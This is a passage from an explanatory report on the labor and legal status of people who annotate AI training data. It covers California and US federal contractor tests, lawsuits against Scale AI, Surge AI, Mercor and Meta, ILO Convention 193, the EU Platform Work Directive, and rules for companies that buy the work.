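The platform would probably lose, because it must satisfy every part of the ABC test. It might have a better chance with people who write model answers, since California exempts some freelance writers, editors and translators from that test. But the exemption requires, among other things, that these workers can set or negotiate their own rates. If the exemption applies, courts use an older test that weighs many factors, chiefly how much control the platform has over the work.

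### The new federal rule

Annotators in many other states depend mainly on federal law, which is less favorable to them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) sets out a final rule the department announced on November 19. The rule replaces one from 2024 and distinguishes workers who are in business for themselves from those who depend economically on a company for work.

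The rule proposed in February gives most weight to two "core factors." IFEBP's *DOL Issues Proposed Rule Clarifying Employee, Independent Contractor Status* (2026), a summary by a benefits-education group, lists them as control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss through her own initiative or investment. Quality standards and deadlines don't count as control under the proposal, according to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026).

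For the annotator in Fresno, the two factors conflict. She sets her own schedule and can work for competitors, which suggests she is a contractor. But she can earn more only by working longer or faster, which suggests she is an employee under a 2021 rule that the department describes as substantially similar to the new one. A court would then have to consider other factors, such as how much skill the work takes, and could decide either way.

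The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the rule, arguing that it will let companies hire contractors with confidence and help sole proprietors stay in business. That is plausible for a plumber with her own tools and customers, but the rule gives annotators and their platforms much less certainty. It also doesn't override state law. Morgan Lewis' *DOL Proposes to Rescind 2024 Independent Contractor Rule and Reinstate 2021 Framework* (2026) warned that employers would still face risks in states with an ABC test, and that courts ultimately decide what the federal statute means.

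### The cases against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Four US cases cover the main claims:

| Case | Court and filing date | Main claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McKinney v. Scale AI* | California state court, December 2024 | Misclassification and unpaid wages | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval; Scale AI denies liability |
| *Schuster v. Scale AI* | Federal court in California, January 2025 | Psychological injury | Unproven allegations |
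| Class action against Surge AI | California state court, May 2025 | Misclassification and unpaid wages | Unproven allegations |
| *White v. Mercor* | Federal court in Texas, May 2026 | Misclassification | Mercor asked the judge in June 2026 to send the case to arbitration |

Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, alleged in his complaint that Scale AI promised recruits $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that he also accused the company of taking periodic screenshots, docking pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moving people to lower-paying projects without notice.

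Scale AI disputed the claims, and the two sides settled through mediation. The settlement covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Preliminary approval means a judge considered the terms reasonable enough to present to those workers. It is not a finding that Scale AI broke the law.

King & Siegel, a firm that represents workers, sees the payment as a sign that Scale AI would have struggled to pass the ABC test. That may be right, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and Meta's investment valued Scale AI at more than $29 billion. Each worker may also receive only a modest amount. If a third went to legal fees and costs and 20,000 people split the rest equally, each would get about $417.

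An earlier case also ended without a decision on employment status. In 2012, crowdworkers sued CrowdFlower, the platform later renamed Figure Eight, for paying less than the federal minimum wage. The case settled for about $585,000.

The Labor Department, which can act without a worker lawsuit, was investigating Scale AI, Upwork and the staffing firm HireArt by August 2024 for possible violations of federal wage law. It dropped the inquiry in May 2025 as the Trump administration relaxed enforcement on contract work, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI labor lawsuit Department of Labor drops its investigation*. A Scale AI spokesperson said that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive." Dropping the inquiry doesn't establish that the company complied with the law.

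The injury suit, *Schuster*, concerns people who wrote or reviewed violent and abusive material. The workers claim depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury, according to the National Law Review. They say they lacked adequate psychological support, while Scale AI has said it warns people about sensitive topics and lets them stop. To win damages, the workers would have to prove that the work caused their illness.

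Employee status could also complicate the workers' injury claims. In California, an employee usually has to claim workers' compensation and can't sue her employer for negligence, while a contractor can sue. But employees can also sue an employer that failed to buy workers' compensation insurance, so the workers could still sue if a court found that Scale AI had misclassified them and left them uninsured.

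The Surge AI complaint resembles McKinney's. It alleges that the company deliberately misclassified annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs," according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). The complaint names Meta and OpenAI among Surge AI's clients, and Clarkson says the claims include unpaid training.

Mercor's contractors don't need to prove they are employees to pursue their lawsuits over its data breach, which HR Dive covered, because a company can also be liable for losing a contractor's data.

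### Arbitration clauses

In *White v. Mercor*, the company's immediate defense was to urge the judge to send the proposed class action to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Scale AI's terms contain a similar clause that covers almost every dispute except small claims, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration Clause*.

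The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that employers can require workers to arbitrate individually and give up the right to sue as a group. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a trial. But someone with a $169 claim can rarely find a lawyer to take it on its own, and an arbitrator's decision isn't binding in other workers' cases. Arbitration clauses are one reason courts have said so little about annotators' status.

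Courts often enforce arbitration clauses in misclassification cases. In November 2025 a federal judge in California sent a salesperson's proposed class action to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *LegalShield Can Arbitrate Proposed Class Case From Ex-Associate* (2025). But workers can sometimes opt out when they sign up. California also lets workers sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, and a company can't make them give up that right entirely.

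Public prosecutors can sue without being bound by a clause that only the workers signed. The San Francisco City Attorney settled with WorkWhile, an app-based staffing company, to return wages to thousands of delivery drivers. A similar case against a data-work platform would avoid the problem of small individual claims, but a prosecutor would have to choose to bring it.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

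The Kenyan cases also concern which company was the employer. Sama hired content moderators in Nairobi to review posts for Facebook. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. He alleges poor conditions and irregular pay, and says he lost his job for trying to form a union.

In 2023 another 185 moderators sued after Sama announced it was leaving content moderation. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports them, says Meta was in fact replacing Sama with another contractor, Majorel, which refused to hire them. The moderators also seek compensation for low pay and for the psychological harm that their medical reports describe. The Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* put their claim at $1.6 billion.

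Meta argued in both cases that it had no activities in Kenya and did not employ the moderators directly, according to Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. Meta also argued that Kenya's constitution doesn't apply to foreign companies beyond the country's borders.

The labor court rejected those objections in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld its rulings in September 2024. The dispute concerned the dismissal of moderators who worked in Nairobi. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the appeal judges also approved the labor court's decision to temporarily halt the dismissals, because the moderators faced an immediate threat of losing their jobs. If the labor court could not act against a foreign client, it would have had little power over a decision the client had allegedly made.

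These rulings require Meta to answer the claims in Kenya but don't decide whether the claims are true. In June 2023 the labor court also provisionally found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer, because Meta supplied the work and the digital workspace and set the performance standards. A court would have to decide that point at trial, on full evidence.

The trial has been delayed. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, and in February 2026 the labor court postponed a ruling in both cases (Capital News, *Kenya*, 2026). According to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026), the question of who is accountable was still open on November 17. Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

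Kenya's government also wants to attract outsourcing jobs. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, which is about a separate case, Gathimba (2026) argues that this has led the government to effectively side with Meta.

### When a developer shares responsibility

Two companies can be joint employers if both control the same person's work. Each may then have to bargain with the worker's union or be liable for unpaid wages. Developers usually argue that they aren't employers because they buy a finished service from a vendor, which hires, pays and supervises the workers. By that reasoning, a developer can set quality standards for the work without employing the people who do it, just as a carmaker can specify the quality of its tires without employing the tire factory's workers.

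That comparison works well when a vendor decides how to produce a dataset and delivers it complete, but less well when the developer writes the rating instructions, supplies the software, sets the time for each task and can have someone removed from the project. The vendor may also be unable to raise pay unless the developer pays more.

Google's AI raters have challenged this division of responsibility. Many were already employees of a vendor, so the dispute was over whether Google also employed them. In 2023 the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces federal union rights, after the vendor Appen dismissed six raters who had campaigned for better working conditions. Appen attributed the dismissals to business conditions.

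The GlobalLogic dismissals of 2025 raised the same issue. *Wired* reported that at least two former workers had complained to the NLRB. One said he had lost his job for raising pay transparency, and the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues. Google said that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers. The claims of retaliation remain allegations, and the dismissals alone don't establish that Google was a joint employer.

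A better test of Google's position came from YouTube Music contractors in Texas employed by the outsourcing firm Cognizant. The NLRB found that Google was their joint employer and in January 2024 ordered it to bargain with their union. Under the board's standard, a client must exercise substantial, direct and immediate control over matters such as pay, hours or supervision to count as a joint employer. But Google's contract with Cognizant had ended by the time a federal appeals court considered the order. In 2025 the court threw the order out because there was no longer a live dispute, without deciding whether the board was right.

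A client that isn't the employer can still be liable for injuries. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle claims by more than 11,000 US moderators, most of whom worked for its vendors. Because workers' compensation generally protects only employers from negligence suits, a client that denies being an employer may give up that defense.

A client may also try to benefit from a vendor's contract with a worker while denying that it is the worker's employer. Courthouse News reports that a woman who moderated TikTok videos for Telus sued TikTok over the risk to her mental health. TikTok argued that the arbitration clause in her Telus contract should apply to her claims against TikTok.

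Joint-employer rules can also discourage developers from setting standards for their vendors, since those standards may become evidence that the developer controls the vendor's workers. In 2024 Google dropped a general requirement that its US suppliers pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. It said the change clarified that it was not the employer of its suppliers' workers. A law that made clients responsible for unpaid wages whether or not they set standards would remove this reason to avoid setting standards. California has such a law for some contracted labor, but it covers work at the client's premises or worksite, so annotators working from home would struggle to use it.

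## What do the new labor rules require?

An annotator who wants sick pay usually has to prove first that she is an employee. A new international treaty and an EU directive also give self-employed people some rights, such as an explanation when software blocks their account. Under both, a guaranteed minimum wage depends on being an employee. The treaty isn't in force yet, and the directive takes effect through national laws. Neither protects an annotator in California.

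### Who Convention 193 covers

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 193, the first binding global standard for platform work. Delegates voted 406 to 8 in favor, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote separately. Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, which supports unions abroad, notes that the only governments to vote no were the United States and New Zealand.

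Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a platform as a company that uses automated decision-making systems to organize or facilitate paid work, and it expressly includes work done online. According to People Matters, Amanda Brown, who negotiated for the workers' side, listed people who label AI training data among those covered.

The International Labour Organization's 2026 platform work convention (No. 193) would cover a website that assigns tasks, scores answers and ranks people, but not one that only lists annotation jobs. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, bases the exclusion of listing sites on the record of the negotiations, in which he assisted the workers' group.

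The treaty has two gaps. A government may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if they raise special problems. It must first consult employers and workers, then give its reasons in its first report to the ILO on applying the treaty. The treaty also leaves out conventional workplaces, even when similar software manages the staff, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out. If an outsourcing firm in Nairobi employs annotators in its own office and sells the finished dataset to a developer, the treaty probably doesn't apply. If the firm supplies those annotators to a platform, it counts as an intermediary, and the government has to decide which obligations to the annotators each company has.

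### What the convention requires

Article 9 requires governments to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how the work is done and how the platform pays for it. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the treaty doesn't impose a particular status. Vogt argues that a country with widespread misclassification could hardly comply without presuming that platform workers are employees. The treaty doesn't require that presumption, though it may be good policy.

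**Pay.** Platforms must pay everyone on time and in full, and explain any deductions. Employees must also get at least the minimum wage and compensation for expenses in line with national law. Governments only have to consider extending the minimum wage to the self-employed, which Vogt calls the treaty's major compromise. This matters a great deal to annotators because the duty to pay in full covers only what the law or the contract says a worker is owed. If a contract says that rejected answers and training are unpaid, this duty doesn't entitle a self-employed annotator to pay for them.

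**Safety.** Governments must act to prevent illness and injury among all platform workers, whatever their status. Workers also have the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano thinks this right should let online workers stop viewing harmful content. That is reasonable for someone in acute distress, but harm from disturbing images often builds up over months, and an annotator may find it hard to show that the next image is an imminent danger. The general duty of prevention suits this gradual harm better, though each government decides what the duty means in practice.

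**Automated decisions.** Before someone starts work, the platform must tell her that it uses software to monitor, evaluate or make decisions about workers, and how far this affects her working conditions and access to work. If software makes a significant decision against her, she can ask for a written explanation. She can also ask for a review if the decision leads to unpaid money, a suspended account or dismissal. Article 15 requires "appropriate human involvement" without defining it. De Stefano and Vogt both say the reviewer must be able to change the outcome.

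**Personal data.** Workers can ask to see, correct and erase their data. Platforms must process data for the legitimate purpose they collected it for, and may not reuse it in ways that conflict with rights in the treaty. A platform that searched its message logs for union organizers would break this rule. It's less clear whether a platform could train an AI model on screen recordings it made to check workers' hours. The treaty doesn't expressly entitle annotators to know which developer is buying their work, and Article 24 directs governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

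**Losing an account.** Article 17 prohibits suspensions and dismissals on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds." De Stefano argues that "unlawful" includes arbitrary decisions and that "suspension" can include cutting off someone's tasks without telling them. But where national law lets a platform end a contractor's agreement for any reason, a court may find that Article 17 adds only the ban on discrimination.

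**Applicable law.** A worker's terms should "preferably" follow the law of the country where she works, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise, and "taking into account the contractual arrangements." Platforms will probably cite the last phrase to defend clauses that apply Californian law. But De Stefano argues that Article 21 promises workers easy access to remedies, which an annotator doesn't have if she must sue abroad over a few hundred dollars. His argument is persuasive, but a court could still disagree because of the word "preferably."

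### Objections to the treaty

Before the final negotiations, the London-based campaign group Privacy International complained in *The ILO Convention on decent work in the the platform economy* that the March 2026 draft had dropped some earlier protections. It wanted stronger rules on software, including the same rights for employees and the self-employed, a public register of automated systems, access to source code, and written explanations without workers having to ask. It also wanted human review of any decision affecting someone's working conditions or access to work.

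The final text contains none of these in full. If software assigns an annotator half as much work as before, the annotator could ask why, but the right to a review doesn't expressly cover reduced work. The group nevertheless welcomed the treaty when the conference adopted it. Tom West, the group's programme director, told Human Rights Watch that the treaty recognized the need for transparency and for rights over personal data.

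The US government objected to binding rules for a fast-changing industry. Its representative said that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation and harm workers," Reuters reported (Le Poidevin, 2026). India, which abstained along with Britain, had also urged caution, according to El Economista's *La OIT adopta primer convenio internacional sobre trabajadores de plataformas digitales* (2026). The US objection has some merit, since a platform facing higher costs may hire fewer people. But the treaty sets no wage or employment status, and governments can choose how to carry out most of it.

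Employers had opposed a treaty from the start. Vogt says that a meeting of experts in 2022 ended without conclusions after a late-night walkout. In *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, written for Littler, a law firm that represents employers, MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu report that some opponents also argued that rules on software exceed the ILO's mandate to regulate labor rather than technology. That would have been a better objection to Privacy International's demand for source code. Suspending workers and withholding their pay are labor matters even when software makes the decision.

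European governments supported the treaty but disliked how it was negotiated. The European Union's *ILC114* (2026), a statement on behalf of its member states, complained that employers and workers had presented governments with a "fait accompli". According to De Stefano, the articles on automated decisions, deactivation and applicable law all came out of closed-door talks between the two groups. As a result, courts will have little negotiating history to consult on the phrases most likely to cause disputes. The conference also ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance.

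### What ratification would change

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers the second ratification. No country appears to have completed ratification by early December 2026, so the treaty can't take effect before December 2027. Lemos and Carvalho (2026) reported on November 12, in *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT*, that Brazil's government had sent the treaty to Congress, where it needs 60 percent of the votes in both houses. Unions in Mauritius met their labor minister in September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

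The ILO's constitution normally gives governments a year to put a new convention before their parliaments, or whichever body can act on it, but they don't have to recommend ratifying it. A country that ratifies must bring its law into line and report to the ILO, which can investigate complaints but can't enforce its findings. An annotator could sue a platform only if national law let her rely on the convention or on rules based on it. Ratification would probably change little for annotators in countries that apply the EU's directive, which is stricter on most of these points, but it could change much more in Kenya or Brazil.

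### The EU's presumption of employment

Besides its data rules, the Platform Work Directive helps people prove they are employees. Under Article 5, the law presumes an employment relationship when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. That burden helps annotators because the platform holds most of the evidence about how its software assigns and scores tasks. Article 21 also lets courts order the platform to disclose that evidence.

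The EU directive's presumption of employment is weaker than California's, which applies unless the company disproves it. An annotator in the EU must first point to facts that indicate control, and each country decides which facts count. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed five signs of control, and any two would have triggered the presumption. Governments couldn't agree on a list, so the final directive doesn't include one.

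This leaves room for courts to disagree, as they did in two cases about small tasks. In 2020 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a platform had employed a man who did almost 3,000 small jobs in 11 months, checking how shops displayed products. He could refuse any job, but the platform gave detailed instructions and offered better access to work to people who completed more jobs. In 2022 France's highest court found no employment relationship in a case about a similar platform, Clic and Walk. The platform could refuse to pay for work that didn't follow its instructions, but the court did not regard this as a power to discipline workers.

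Many annotation platforms reject work without paying for it, as Clic and Walk did, and also reward people who keep accepting tasks. It may therefore help an annotator to save evidence of timers, rankings and lost access to projects, because rejected tasks alone may not be enough to show employment. For contracts that began before December 2, 2026, the presumption of employment covers only the period from that date, so claims for pay from before then depend on older national law.

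### Decisions that a person must make

Articles 10 and 11 protect self-employed annotators too. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Software may flag an annotator for suspected cheating, but it can't lock her out by itself. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

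If a platform suspends an annotator on March 1, 2027 because software flagged her answers as chatbot-written, it must give her written reasons by that day, and a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts. If she asks for a review on March 3, the platform must reply in writing by March 17. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, compensate her. Convention 193 calls only for an explanation and a review "without unreasonable delay."

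A platform could appear to meet these rules by having someone approve hundreds of suspensions an hour. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applying the GDPR found that Uber employees had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers, so it treated the decisions as automated. An annotator challenging her suspension could ask who reviewed her case, what that person looked at, and how often reviewers overrule the software.

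### Late countries and distant platforms

Some countries had a presumption of employment before the directive's deadline of December 2, 2026. Spain's, from 2021, covers only delivery riders, not annotators. Belgium and Portugal introduced broader ones in 2023. A country with such a law may still need to add the directive's rules on software and personal data. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to act, so an annotator can't assume the new rights apply where she lives.

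If a government is late in passing the required law, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. This may speed up the law, but the annotator receives none of the money. She can sometimes claim damages from the government if its failure to act on a sufficiently clear right caused her loss. Such a claim could take years and cost far more than a typical annotator's unpaid wages.

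A US platform with no European office must follow the national rules of the EU country where an annotator works, but holding it to them takes a court with the power to hear the case and some way to enforce the judgment. EU law lets employees sue a foreign employer in the country where they usually work, and a contract can't take away the basic protections of that country's labor law. Self-employed annotators have no such guarantee, so one whose contract sends disputes to arbitration in California may first have to convince a European judge that it was really an employment contract.

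Even if she wins, the platform may have no European bank account to collect from. An intermediary in the EU can be easier to pursue. Article 3 requires governments to protect people who work through intermediaries as well as those who contract directly with a platform, and it suggests making both companies liable where appropriate. Regulators also have some influence over a platform that wants to keep recruiting in Europe. The GDPR generally requires foreign companies that monitor people in the EU to appoint a representative there, whom regulators and workers can contact.

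### Rules for the companies that buy the work

Some proposals put duties on the buyer instead. AB 2653, a 2026 California bill, proposed a "sweatfree" code for AI data work bought by the state. California already has such a code for uniforms and other goods. Suppliers certify that their goods were not made under sweatshop conditions or with forced labor. If a supplier breaks the code, the state can cancel its contract or temporarily bar it from bidding.

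The main argument for extending this approach is that a purchasing rule can protect an annotator in Nairobi as well as one in Fresno, without a court first deciding who employs her. The state is also free to choose what it buys. The main argument against it is that AI developers may not have the pay records they would need to comply. If the state orders a labeled dataset, the supplier can show who labeled it and what they earned. But if a school district licenses a chatbot, thousands of people may have trained it over several years through a dozen vendors. A rule that covered only datasets would be easy to enforce but would miss most of the labor behind the AI that governments use. Including chatbots would reach that labor, but the rule would probably have to start with new work and give developers time to collect records.

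The EU's supply-chain law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, has a wider reach but now applies to far fewer companies. It requires large companies to look for serious human-rights harms among their suppliers, including unsafe work and unfair pay, and to prevent or reduce them. In early 2026 the EU raised the thresholds from 1,000 to 5,000 employees and from €450 million to €1.5 billion in turnover. A company from outside the EU is covered if its turnover in the EU is more than €1.5 billion, however many employees it has. Google and Microsoft are well above that threshold, but most data-work platforms are not.

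Companies must comply from July 2029. Annotators and their unions will be able to complain to a covered developer about a vendor, even if the developer never hired anyone directly. But the changes removed an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue for damages, so their right to sue will depend on national law. The changes also limit what covered companies may demand from smaller suppliers. A developer could find it harder to get pay records from a platform with a few hundred staff, although it needs those records most.

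Kenyan lawmakers have considered the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill of 2024, which would protect foreign clients by making the outsourcing firm responsible for workers' claims. Supporters hope this will attract more outsourcing jobs. Former moderators had asked parliament for nearly the opposite in a 2023 petition, which called for the law to regulate outsourced technology work and recognize harmful content as a hazard of the job.

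The bill would at least make clear whom a worker should sue, but an outsourcing firm may leave the business or run out of money. Making both the firm and its client liable would be just as clear, and the two could decide in their contract who ultimately pays.

### Three annotators, one task

Suppose three people compare chatbot answers to messages about domestic violence, all for the same large US developer. Claire in Lyon and Dana in Fresno are contractors for an American platform with no EU office. Wanjiru in Nairobi is an employee of a local outsourcing firm. Each has finished 40 hours of work when software flags her comments as chatbot-written. All three lose access to the task and don't get paid for those hours.

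| What she wants | Claire, French freelancer | Wanjiru, Kenyan employee | Dana, Californian contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for 40 hours | From the platform, under her contract | From the outsourcing firm, as wages | From the platform, under her contract |
| An explanation | From the platform: written reasons and a review within two weeks, once French law applies the directive | From the firm, which must normally hear her side before dismissing her | From the platform, under privacy rules that take effect in January 2027 |
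| Employee status | She must show signs of control; the platform must then disprove employment | She already has it | The platform must pass the ABC test |
| Protection from disturbing material | Mostly depends on employee status | From the firm, under safety and work-injury law | Mostly depends on employee status |
| Her data | From the platform, and from the developer if it decides how to use the data | From the firm, under Kenya's Data Protection Act | From the platform, under the Consumer Privacy Act |

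Claire has the strongest right to challenge the software's decision, if France has implemented the directive. Until it does, she can use the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made entirely by software. French law has traditionally presumed that people who register as self-employed are not employees. A court would have to reconcile this with the directive's opposite presumption, and the Clic and Walk ruling would help the platform.

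Wanjiru doesn't have to argue about her status, so she has the simplest claim for wages. But the firm can pay only what it has, and her rights against the developer are uncertain while the Kenyan cases against Meta continue. If the 2024 bill became law, she would probably lose the chance to sue the developer over her employment. Even if Kenya ratified Convention 193, it would help her only if her firm was supplying workers to a platform. From 2029 she could complain to the developer under the EU's due diligence law.

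She might have another option if her employer belonged to a French group. A 2017 French law requires the largest French companies to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular subcontractors. In 2023, the French outsourcing company Teleperformance bought Majorel, the contractor that took over Facebook moderation from Sama. An employee of a company like Majorel could therefore ask a French court to order the parent company to meet its duties, though she would need a lawyer in France.

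Dana earns $20 an hour, so the platform owes her $800 if her work was genuine. A California law in force since 2025 lets some freelancers claim up to twice what a client failed to pay on time, which would be up to $1,600 for Dana. The law covers listed professions such as writing and translation. Dana would have a fair argument if the platform had hired her to write model answers, but comparing answers probably doesn't qualify.

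From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations will also require companies to explain, on request, how software made certain decisions about contractors' work and pay. This requirement applies only when the software largely replaces human judgment, so the platform may reply that an employee approved Dana's suspension. Unlike Claire, Dana has no general right to have a person make that decision.

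### Will the work move elsewhere?

A platform can avoid rules that depend on where annotators live by recruiting elsewhere. Work may already have moved between low-wage countries for this reason. In April 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Facebook moderation once done in Nairobi had moved to Accra, Ghana, where moderators were also preparing legal action. The lawsuits in Kenya may have contributed to the move, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

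Pay differences suggest that the danger is greatest for those countries. In the surveys of data workers, typical pay was about $1.15 an hour in Kenya and $1.22 in Egypt. If new rules raised the cost of Kenyan work by 20 percent, to $1.38, a buyer who cared only about price would have reason to choose Egypt. A similar increase in France would matter less, because French work already costs about ten times as much as Kenyan work. A developer that still hires in France probably needs something it can't get for less elsewhere, such as French speakers or knowledge of French law.

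Many tasks require local knowledge. The Pluralis team, for example, could not have replaced its Taiwanese annotators with cheaper ones elsewhere. Outlining cars in photographs requires much less local knowledge, and the people who do such work are usually the worst paid. Kenya therefore runs a bigger risk of losing work than France does if it regulates alone.

Convention 193 would reduce that risk if Kenya, Ghana and Egypt all ratified it, although their minimum wages would still differ. Rules for buyers are harder to avoid. A developer covered by the EU's due diligence law has the same duties whether its vendor is in Nairobi or Accra, and could escape them only by giving up most of its European sales. It could still drop vendors in countries it considers risky. Workers would benefit more if it tried to fix the problem first, and the law requires this in most cases, with ending the contract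 as a last resort.
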